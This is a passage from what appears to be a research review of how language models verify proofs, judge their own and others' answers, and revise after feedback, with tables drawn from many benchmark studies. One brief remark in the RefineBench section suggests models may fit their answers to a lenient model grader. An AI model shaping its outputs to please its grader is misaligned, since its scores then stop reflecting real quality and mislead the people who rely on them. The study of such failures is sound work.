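GPT-OSS-120B did much better in another test. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that three proprietary models wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Experts graded every step of each solution. A checker also judges every step, and it counts as rejecting a solution if it rejects any step. GPT-OSS-120B's balanced F1 of 83.7 on whole solutions and its balanced accuracy together imply that it rejected about 80% or more of the flawed ones.

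Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. Judging each step gives a checker many chances to notice an error. The olympiad problems may also suit GPT-OSS-120B better, since it could prove only 20.5% of Kong and colleagues' undergraduate problems and 2.2% of their doctoral ones. Many of the flawed olympiad solutions came from Claude Sonnet 4, whose errors were the easiest to catch.

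Weaker models in *Hard2Verify* marked nearly every step as correct. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without comment. Longer thinking helped, with GPT-OSS-120B's step-level score rising from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over several quick checks did not help GPT-OSS-20B.

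### Missed gaps and rejected trifles

GPT-5.5-xhigh often rejects sound proofs. In Kong and colleagues' error analysis, it rejected 95 sound proofs and accepted 112 flawed ones. In 94 of the 95 rejections it was too strict, treating routine omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as real errors. The prompt's instruction to "judge conservatively" when a step lacks justification may encourage this. But with the same prompt, Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 sound proofs and accepted 251 flawed ones.

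Flaws in a proof's reasoning or structure, such as an unjustified leap, a circular argument or an incomplete case analysis, made up 88% of the flaws GPT-5.5-xhigh missed and 84% of those Intern-S2-Preview-35B missed. A model that checks each line separately can miss such a flaw because every line may be true.

Kong and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5-xhigh makes relatively few errors of this kind in its own proofs, and conclude that avoiding an error is a different skill from spotting it. Their counts only weakly support this. They show which errors the model missed but not how many of the same kind it caught, and many of the proofs it checked may have come from weaker models, which make more of these errors.

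### Whether good provers are good checkers

Kong and colleagues compared the two skills more directly by having 11 models write proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems and check 91 existing proofs of the same problems. They computed rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

| Measure of checking, with reasons scored | Rank correlation with proving |
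|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 0.784 |
| Sound proofs accepted | −0.492 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.214 |

Better provers rejected more flawed proofs, but they also tended to reject more sound ones, so their overall scores were hardly better. GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best prover, solving 62.1% of the problems, but its balanced F1 as a checker was only 58.0. GLM-5.2 proved only 36.0% but had the highest balanced F1, 68.1. With only 11 models, a rank correlation must be above roughly 0.6 or below −0.6 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only the correlation between proving ability and rejecting flawed proofs is.

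This result fits two explanations for why models accept too many flawed proofs. A model that cannot prove a theorem may not see what a proof of it lacks, which would explain GPT-OSS-120B's low rejection rate. But Claude Opus 4.8 was the third-best prover and still accepted more than half of the flawed proofs, so models also seem to differ in how much doubt it takes for them to reject a proof. Further training can change that threshold, as it did for Kong and colleagues' own checker.

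### What over-acceptance does in use

An accepted draft is also less trustworthy when fewer of the drafts were sound to begin with. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are sound. At the verdict-only rates above, GPT-OSS-120B would accept 19 of the sound drafts and 49 of the flawed ones, so 28% of the drafts it accepted would be sound. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would accept about 16 sound drafts and 24 flawed ones, so 40% of its accepted drafts would be sound.

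| Share of all drafts that are sound | Sound among those GPT-OSS-120B accepts | Sound among those DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts | Sound among those GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 40% | 42% |
| 50% | 61% | 73% | 75% |
| 80% | 86% | 91% | 92% |

When a checker accepts a proof, the odds that the proof is sound are multiplied by the ratio of the checker's acceptance rate for sound proofs to its rate for flawed ones. This ratio is 95.2/61.3, or about 1.6, for GPT-OSS-120B and 78.1/29.4, or about 2.7, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If 20% of proofs are sound, the initial odds are 1 to 4, and a checker would need a ratio of 36 for 90% of the proofs it accepts to be sound. To reach that ratio while still accepting 78.1% of sound proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to cut its acceptance rate for flawed ones from 29.4% to about 2%.

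Rejections are much more reliable at that starting point, since about 97% of the drafts that GPT-OSS-120B rejected would be flawed. A loop that revises only rejected drafts would therefore rarely risk damaging a sound draft, but it would leave most flawed drafts unrevised.

Huang and Yang's pipeline can filter out more flawed drafts because it requires a draft to pass five checks in a row. With the 10% repair and damage rates assumed earlier, its formula gives a run that starts from a wrong draft a 51% chance of ending with a right one if GPT-OSS-120B does the checking, and a 97% chance if DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. These figures assume independent checks, and they would fall to 6% and 19% if a checker always repeated its first verdict on a draft. The formula also leaves out the give-up rule, which would stop many of the runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept rejecting sound drafts.

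### Checking their own answers

VerifierBench mixes proofs from various models, so its rates mostly describe how well models judge other models' work. A model may judge its own work worse, because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also keep the model from noticing it.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 open-weight models and nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's gain as the share of right answers among those it accepts, minus the share among all answers. In the example above, GPT-OSS-120B's gain is 28 − 20, or 8 points. The reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking other models in their own family, and most from checking models in other families.

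Part of this pattern comes from the measure. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 40% of all answers are right, 67% of the accepted answers will be right, a gain of 27 points. If 90% of all answers are right, that rises to 96% of the accepted answers, a gain of 6 points. A strong model checking its own answers resembles the second case, while the average for checking other families includes weaker models with more errors to filter out.

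How often models accept wrong answers does not depend on starting accuracy in this way, and it supports the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues found that stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Models accepted wrong solutions more often when those solutions more closely resembled their own. In the two Qwen families, reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

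The mistakes a strong model still makes may be harder for any checker to spot. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so favouritism cannot fully explain the result. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which compares 7,200 verdicts on answers to questions about medical images, provides more direct evidence of favouritism. Models favoured their own answers over other models' and, on average, did so more strongly when the answers were wrong.

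A simple self-check also failed to help smaller models with easy problems. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, and none became more accurate.

### What models do after their first answer

Reasoning models often keep working after reaching an answer, which lets researchers study checking within a single chain of thought. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight open-weight reasoning models (7 to 685 billion parameters) on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of its marks. Kang and colleagues treated everything after the first such answer as reflection and compared each answer with the next.

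More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The work after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because most first answers were right and a good check should leave those unchanged. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found its first answer, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting the model continue had therefore corrected a net 4 answers in every 100, about a fifth of the 19 that were wrong at first. The detector sometimes makes mistakes, so the true share may be smaller, but reflection clearly fixes some errors.

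*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that when models check an answer, they mostly restate their earlier reasoning and seldom identify why an attempt failed. The paper also examines 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ, another open-weight model, had failed to correct a wrong first answer. When prompted to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change strategy, the models sometimes corrected the answer, so they could sometimes check better than they did by default.

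Training on reflection did not make models much better at correcting themselves. Kang and colleagues made six versions of a set of long solutions, cutting them off after the first through sixth appearance of an answer, and trained two small models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longest version instead of the shortest raised accuracy by about 4 points on average. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3. Adding more training examples in which a wrong answer was corrected did not make the models more likely to correct their own wrong answers.

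Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but the contribution of later reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This supports Shao and colleagues' claim that training on final answers does little to improve self-checking, at least the checking that follows a first answer.

### Choosing among several answers

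A model that can recognise a sound solution should be able to pick one out of several attempts. Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* by having two proprietary models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, write eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems and choose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a wrong one on 11 of those, so its final choice was right on only 41.9% of the 86.

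Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the possible improvement and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. If that means improvement over an average single attempt, GPT-5.4-mini's single attempts were right about 35% of the time, and its judgement added about 7 percentage points out of a possible 20. Majority voting did not solve the problem either, because the answers varied too much.

Jain writes in the abstract that this gap widens as models become more capable, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend. The effects of an outside checker were also small. A stronger model from another family improved the choice by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). The results also may not apply to open-weight reasoning models. The 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues used was right in 74% to 83% of its single runs on AIME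 problems, so GPT-5.4-mini may have had little time to think or been given harder problems.

Open-weight models have a similar difficulty, but it depends partly on how they are asked to choose. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had models write 16 solutions to each problem and score each one from 1 to 10. The scores often failed to separate good solutions from bad. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B gave the top score to 12 of its 16 programs, although only four were correct.

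Singh and colleagues then showed the model two solutions at a time and asked it to score both. They repeated this for many pairs, mostly of solutions whose scores so far were similar, and gave more weight to clear wins. This method raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on one set of programming problems from 66.1% to 73.3%. On another problem, only one of Qwen3-4B's 16 programs was correct. That program got 8 and a wrong one got 10 when they were scored separately, but the correct one ranked first when the programs were compared in pairs.

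Comparing solutions still worked better than scoring them separately when both methods used the same number of calls. At 64 calls, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on programming problems with comparisons and about 33% with separate scores. Some of the failure that Jain describes may therefore come from asking a model to judge solutions one at a time. But comparison needs several drafts, and it picks the best one without showing whether that draft is correct. A loop that revises a single draft still needs a way to judge that draft on its own.

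For small models, a majority vote is usually a better guide than the model's own judgement. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) examines models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in cases where the checker disagreed with the majority answer and exactly one of them was right. The checker was right in 12.5% to 21.4% of these cases on grade-school problems and in 3.6% to 33.3% on harder ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's figures are especially uncertain because it had only 8 such disagreements on the grade-school problems and 24 on the harder ones.

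### Checking before the first answer

Reasoning models may do their most useful checking before they state an answer. Studies of what happens afterwards would miss this checking, and a later check would add little because the model would already have fixed the mistakes it could see. Lu and colleagues suggest this as a reason strong reasoning models gain so little from self-checking. They searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases are evidence that a model habitually checks its work, but not that the checks are effective.

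In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) give a theoretical argument for why early checks could matter so much. They model reasoning as a series of choices and examine what a model can learn from a failed attempt. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, each with two options, and only one of the 1,024 possible paths is right. If the model can find the first wrong step after each failure, it learns the right option for that step, so it needs at most 11 attempts. If it can tell only that the last step was wrong, each failure rules out a single path, and it may need hundreds of attempts.

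Their general result is similar. When reflection finds the earliest error often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. When it finds only late errors, reflecting on failed attempts has no such advantage over solving the problem afresh. The result assumes that the model does not return to a path it has rejected, but Cheng and colleagues found that models tend to stay close to drafts even after rejecting them.

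Wolf and colleagues also estimated how likely real reasoning models were to finish AIME 2025 problems correctly from successive points in their chains of thought. Passages of self-correction sometimes raised that chance sharply and sometimes lowered it.

In a more direct test, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026, *FoE*) inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's chain of thought telling it that it had made an error early on. When the prompt came during the model's first solution, the model actually corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. When it came during a later solution in the same chain, the model did so in only about 5%. More often it made a superficial edit and kept the faulty reasoning, or refused to change anything. Timing explains some of this difference, because the errors were all made early and the model had built more reasoning on them by the time a later prompt came.

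Kang and colleagues found that more reflection in the training data improved the model's first answer, which is also consistent with early checking being useful. However, they suggest instead that longer solutions help by showing the model more ways to approach a problem. A clearer test would remove the checking before the first answer and measure how much accuracy falls.

If early checking does work, the wrong answers that remain mostly contain errors the model missed while solving. The same model is then likely to miss many of them again when it rechecks its work, so a good solver can still be a poor judge of its finished drafts. This cannot explain why models accept other models' flawed proofs in VerifierBench, because they had no earlier chance to correct those proofs.

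## Is their feedback good enough to improve the next attempt?

In a revision loop, rejecting a flawed draft is only useful if the next draft is better. The model has to notice that something is wrong, say what is wrong and where, and then repair it. Many large models can repair a draft when someone else tells them what is wrong and where, but they improve it little when they have to find the faults themselves. Small open-weight models often fail at the repair too.

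A model can correctly detect an error and still suggest a poor fix. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic that had finished the first of two training stages. It correctly detected an error in another model's solution, but its suggestion was so poor that the revision was also wrong. Some correct rejections in VerifierBench also rested on wrong reasons.

### RefineBench

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Mathematics makes up 32% of the problems, humanities and social science 19%, statistics 16% and law 14%. The sources include Korean university essay exams and the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions on what a good answer should contain, and GPT-4.1 marks every answer against it. An answer passes only if it satisfies the whole checklist.

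Each model wrote an answer and then had up to four chances to revise it, for a maximum of five turns. Without feedback, the model had to decide for itself whether to revise and what to change. With full feedback, the prompt listed the checklist items that the last answer had missed. With partial feedback, the prompt listed missed items from only part of the checklist, and the model had to find any other faults itself.

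| Model | First answer passes | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.5% | 13.9% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 16.0% | 17.4% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

Without feedback, scores hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1, which Lee and colleagues presumably calculated from unrounded scores. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

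Full feedback raised scores greatly, though less evenly than the paper's summary suggests. The summary states that most open-weight models with at least 70 billion parameters pass 90%, but in the results DeepSeek-R1 is the only open-weight model that does. Llama 3.1 405B reached 64.9%. Ten of the 16 proprietary models passed 90%.

Small models made much less use of the same help. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scores with full feedback rose from 22.7% at 1.5 billion parameters to 44.8% at 7 billion and 57.6% at 32 billion. Small models do better on the easier task of improving an answer on one criterion at a time. In *CriticGen* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B improved the answer in 69.5% of such cases and made it worse in 10.8%. After training on evaluation and revision, it improved the answer in 73.2% of cases and made it worse in 6.7%.

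A limit of 10,000 tokens per reply may have lowered the reasoning models' scores in RefineBench. GPT-5's first answers satisfied the whole checklist more often than GPT-4.1's (27.5% against 23.4%) but met fewer individual items (53.4% against 67.9%), as expected if the limit cut some replies short. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B also scored higher with full feedback than the reasoning version (89.5% against 77.5%).

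### Finding the fault or fixing it

When the feedback covered half of the checklist, the models fixed most of the faults it named and few of the others. This suggests they mainly struggle to find what to change. Lee and colleagues also gave two models the complete checklist, so these models knew the standard but still had to check their own answers against it.

| Passes at the fifth turn | No feedback | Whole checklist | Missed items |
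|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

For both models, roughly two-thirds of the benefit of full feedback came from seeing the standard. Lee and colleagues conclude that models have some ability to refine but struggle to identify what needs fixing. That is fair, but a hidden checklist also tests whether the writer can guess what the examiners wanted. An essay can be free of mistakes and still leave out a point on the checklist, which the writer couldn't discover by checking the essay.

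The feedback is also better than a model could normally write for itself. Lee and colleagues had language models draft most of the checklists from reference answers, then edited them by hand, so feedback on a missed item can reveal part of the solution. The scores with full feedback are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a self-checking loop would achieve.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. Experts approved 96.1% of a sample of 854 checklist items, and GPT-4.1 agreed with experts 90% of the time on whether an answer satisfied an item. If the other 10% were random mistakes, even a perfect answer would pass a ten-item checklist only 35% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% with full feedback, so the mistakes can't be random. GPT-4.1 may be lenient, or the models may have fitted their answers to it, since its verdicts determine both the feedback and the next score. This risk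 is a milder form of the one Dang and colleagues found in Huang and Yang's pipeline.

### DeepSeek-R1 from turn to turn

DeepSeek-R1's pass rate stayed nearly constant over the five turns, but the share of checklist items that its answers satisfied fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. Lee and colleagues published the changes behind this fall as changes in responses, but the totals match the item scores, so the table lists them as shares of all checklist items.

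| | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First revision | 42.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 53.3% |
| Second revision | 25.0% | 19.1% | 8.1% | 47.8% |

In the first revision, the model broke about 6% of the items it had right and fixed 3% of those it had wrong. In the second, it broke 43% and fixed 14%. Little changed after that. Since the number of full passes stayed about the same, most of the items it broke must have been in answers that already had errors.

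The model also used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer. In one published example, it repeatedly reconsidered its approach in the first turn, but by the third it described the solution as complete and needing no substantive changes. The reduced reasoning may not explain the whole loss, because a revision that merely shortened the answer would also fail items that the earlier answer had satisfied.

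DeepSeek-R1 is atypical of open-weight reasoning models on this measure. None of the other nine lost more than 1.5 points, and Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 43.3% to 49.4%.

### Knowing where the error is

The idea that finding errors is the bottleneck goes back at least to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). They showed models step-by-step solutions to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and asked for the first wrong step. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time, although non-experts agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

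They then tested repair separately, with the older Google model PaLM 2. A program deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, then had the model write a different step and finish the solution. Across five tasks, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the program cut the solution at a random step. Cutting at the first wrong step also turned fewer right answers into wrong ones, at most 11% compared with up to 16% for random cuts.

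The true location clearly helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. PaLM 2 also never read any criticism, and the mistake was no longer in its context. The experiment therefore avoids the problem Cheng and colleagues found, in which a wrong draft can mislead a model even when the prompt labels it as wrong. So Tyen and colleagues showed that restarting from the right place helps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar benefit when models choose the place themselves. Models corrected more solutions known to be wrong when the reasoning consisted of separate, numbered thoughts than when it was one continuous chain.

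In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured each step of self-correction separately. Three models, none of them a reasoning model, first attempted 500 of the more complex grade-school word problems. For each wrong solution, Li tested whether the model could recognise that the solution was wrong, fix it without help, and fix it with a hint about where the error was.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Repaired unaided | Repaired with a location hint |
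|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

These results don't contradict those of Tyen and colleagues, because the hints came from the models' own attempts to locate the error and could be wrong. A wrong hint can lead the model to revise a correct step and leave the real mistake in place. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired three more solutions with hints than without.

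Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 solutions but had flagged only 15 as wrong in a separate check, so at least 28 of the repairs were to solutions it had not flagged. It probably made many of these repairs by working through the problem again.

Li also suggests why DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three, repaired the smallest share of its errors. Strong models make fewer of the arithmetic slips that a second look can catch, so a larger share of their errors comes from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. By the models' own classification, calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

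This is plausible, and it fits the idea that a good solver's remaining errors are the ones it tends to miss. But the evidence is thin. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek-Chat's true repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. The classification also puts 44% of DeepSeek-Chat's errors in one category, but no whole number of errors out of 30 rounds to 44%, so it must be based on a different number of errors.

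### Repeating the fault just criticised

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a task with many possible answers but strict rules: write trick questions that each have an obvious but wrong answer and a single right one. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. The models were not allowed to reuse questions from published tests of this kind.

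Three of the eight models also judged all the questions. The judges' verdicts showed which questions had failed, so the models did not have to find the failures when revising. They explained each failure, wrote advice for avoiding it, and tried again, which raised the share of valid questions from 23% to 44%. But 85.4% of the second attempts that failed broke the same rule as the first. In one session, o4-mini chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads, wrongly stating that it was not in the published tests. On its second attempt, it chose the same puzzle and gave the same justification.

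A few kinds of failure were very common, so many second failures would have matched the first by chance. If the second failures had been drawn at random from the same mix, 74.7% would have matched, about 11 points below the observed 85.4%.

The published counts imply a repair rate of about 28% on second attempts, hardly more than the 23% success rate on first attempts. The repair rate was about 35% when the model used its explanation of the failure, 26% with keywords, 24% with instructions and 27% when it was simply asked for a replacement. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having another try. Weatherhead and colleagues found no advantage for reasoning models. Their judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so small differences between the methods mean little.

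### Scoring feedback by the revision it produces

Researchers can grade feedback by judging whether it is specific and accurate, or by checking whether the next answer is right. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the second method because a critique can reach the correct verdict and still be poor. When human reviewers read critiques from an earlier benchmark that graded only the verdict, they found that about a third of those with a correct verdict were of low quality.

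In *RealCritic*, a model criticises a solution and corrects it in the same reply, and its score is the share of corrected answers that are right. Across eight sets of mathematics and science problems, criticising their own solutions lowered the accuracy of the four open-weight models by 1.8 to 5.1 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, the only reasoning model tested, gained 3.3 points.

The results behind that average vary widely. On a set of college mathematics problems, o1-mini's score rose from 20.1% to 44.1%. The other models scored at least 40% on their first attempt, so some of o1-mini's first answers may have failed for a simple reason such as the wrong format. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, its score fell by 23 and 28 points.

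A model may also reach a right revision by solving the problem again rather than by using its criticism. When Qwen2.5-72B criticised and revised other models' solutions, half of which were right, 57.2% were right after revision. It scored 64.0% when it solved the same problems directly. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and checked the replies to discourage fresh solutions, but they could not rule them out.

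The problem grows as models improve. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes models that play a student with a particular misconception and then receive feedback. Strong models usually switched to the right answer even when the feedback was generic or addressed a different misconception.

A fair test of feedback needs a placebo: feedback that looks similar but lacks the useful content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested small code models this way and found no practical difference between real criticism and the placebo. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a comparison in which a panel of models reviewed solutions and either just marked the faulty steps or gave fuller feedback on them.

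| Feedback | Wrong answers repaired, of 372 | Right answers spoiled, of 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | 39.2% | 5.3% |
| Fuller feedback | 48.7% | 3.6% |

Here the added content improved both rates, so models can use a good explanation. But the feedback came from a panel, and a single model reviewing its own work may not write anything as useful.

### When correct feedback does not lead to a repair

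Good outside feedback usually helps, and weaker models have the most to gain. In *CriticEval* (2024), the older open-weight model InternLM2-20B scored 10.3 on correcting answers to objective tasks with its own feedback and 50.5 with human feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted faults in good answers, for example by reversing a condition in a program. Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% of the faults unaided and 77.9% with feedback. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 86.3% to 95.6%.

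They also found that model judges can miss such repairs. When Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted fault only with feedback, a stronger Gemini model compared the revisions made with and without feedback and preferred the repaired one just 54.6% of the time. A loop that keeps whichever version a judge prefers overall could therefore discard a real repair. A checklist reduces this risk because it has an item for the particular fault.

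Models often leave errors in place even when the feedback is correct. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) distinguishes three ways a revision can go wrong: the model changes something that was right to something wrong, ignores the feedback, or makes new errors in the reasoning that follows.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models improve when given nearly ideal feedback. GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and explained each mistake without revealing the answer. The models then had up to ten rounds to correct themselves. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 46.7% when the feedback said only that the answer was wrong. But every model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the only reasoning model in the study, scored lower than it would have if it had used all the feedback.

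Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved, with and without extended thinking. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the task, to the model not using feedback that was clear and accurate. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed improved the results but did not close the gap.

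The cause is unclear. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found no clear link with the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps or how familiar the subject probably was from training. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain it.

One possible cause, at least in small models, is a tendency to repeat earlier text. The agents in *Feedback That Backfires* would never have written the failed command before trying it, but after seeing it fail they repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, and the error message made little difference.

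Models can also abandon correct answers when the feedback is wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that received the same message whether its answer was right or wrong. When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It treated the message as an instruction to change its answer. In a revision loop, a checker that often rejects sound drafts could therefore be worse than no checker.

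## Does revising beat keeping the answer or sampling a new one?

Revising tends to raise accuracy when a model starts out mostly wrong or when its answers are easy to check, and often lowers it when the model was already mostly right. Taking a vote over new attempts is a stronger baseline than keeping the first answer. Revising a single draft beats voting in some comparisons but not others, and the clearest improvements over voting come from methods that show the model several drafts at once.

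### The break-even rule

By the earlier formula, where *a* is the accuracy before revision, a revision raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*r* exceeds *ad*, or

*r* > *d* × *a*/(1 − *a*).

The last factor is the number of right answers for every wrong one. It equals 1 at a starting accuracy of 50%, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95%, even repairing every wrong answer cannot make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5%. Revision breaks even when the starting accuracy equals *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is also the loop's long-run share of right answers.

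Whether revising improves accuracy depends heavily on how often the first answers are right. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,319 grade-school word problems and revised each answer once. Revising made 44 of its 230 right answers wrong (19.1%) and corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong ones (35.0%), so accuracy rose by 25.5 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would gain 3.5 points from corrections and lose 17.2 to new errors, a net loss of about 14 points.

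| Model and task | Accuracy before | *r* | *d* | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school problems | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, grade-school problems | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, questions on a passage | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, questions on a passage | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |

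The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one, so even that smaller share outnumbered its corrections. The DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model in the table, started with high accuracy and still improved, because it corrected nearly half of its wrong answers and made few of its right ones wrong.

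### One revision by 29 open-weight models

Zhang's study covers 29 open-weight models and three tasks: solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K), answering yes-or-no questions about a short passage (BoolQ), and judging whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

The break-even rule explains part of this pattern. Every model started with between 78% and 91% accuracy on BoolQ, so each had at least 3.5 right answers it could get wrong on revision for every wrong one it could correct. But the five models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs all lost accuracy on BoolQ and gained it on GSM8K, even the 70-billion-parameter one, which started at nearly the same accuracy on both. This is probably because a chain of arithmetic contains more to check than a yes-or-no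 judgement does.

The Corr2Cause gains should be interpreted cautiously. Three models scored exactly 84.77% before revision, which would happen if each gave the more common answer, probably "no", to every question. The revision prompt asked models to correct any answer that the premise did not justify, which may push them towards "no". Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% could therefore come more from answering "no" more often than from better reasoning.

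The low scores on grade-school problems also look odd. Llama-3.1-8B solved 17.4% of them, yet in tests by Bilal and colleagues it solved 46.4% of a set of harder, contest-style problems at the first attempt. The lower score probably reflects Zhang's setup more than the model's ability. For one other model, Zhang gives a limit of 256 tokens per reply. If Llama had a similar limit, its replies may have been cut off mid-calculation, and a revision that only supplied the missing answer would count as a repair. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 1,024 tokens for thinking and ran out in 650 of its 1,319 first attempts.

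The procedure also differed between models. Some had to reply with "keep" or "change", and the system kept the first answer if it found no usable decision. OLMo-3-7B's accuracy stayed the same on GSM8K because this rule kept 1,301 of its answers, 432 of them by default. Other models wrote a new answer that always replaced the old one. Differences between models in this study may therefore be partly due to the procedures used.

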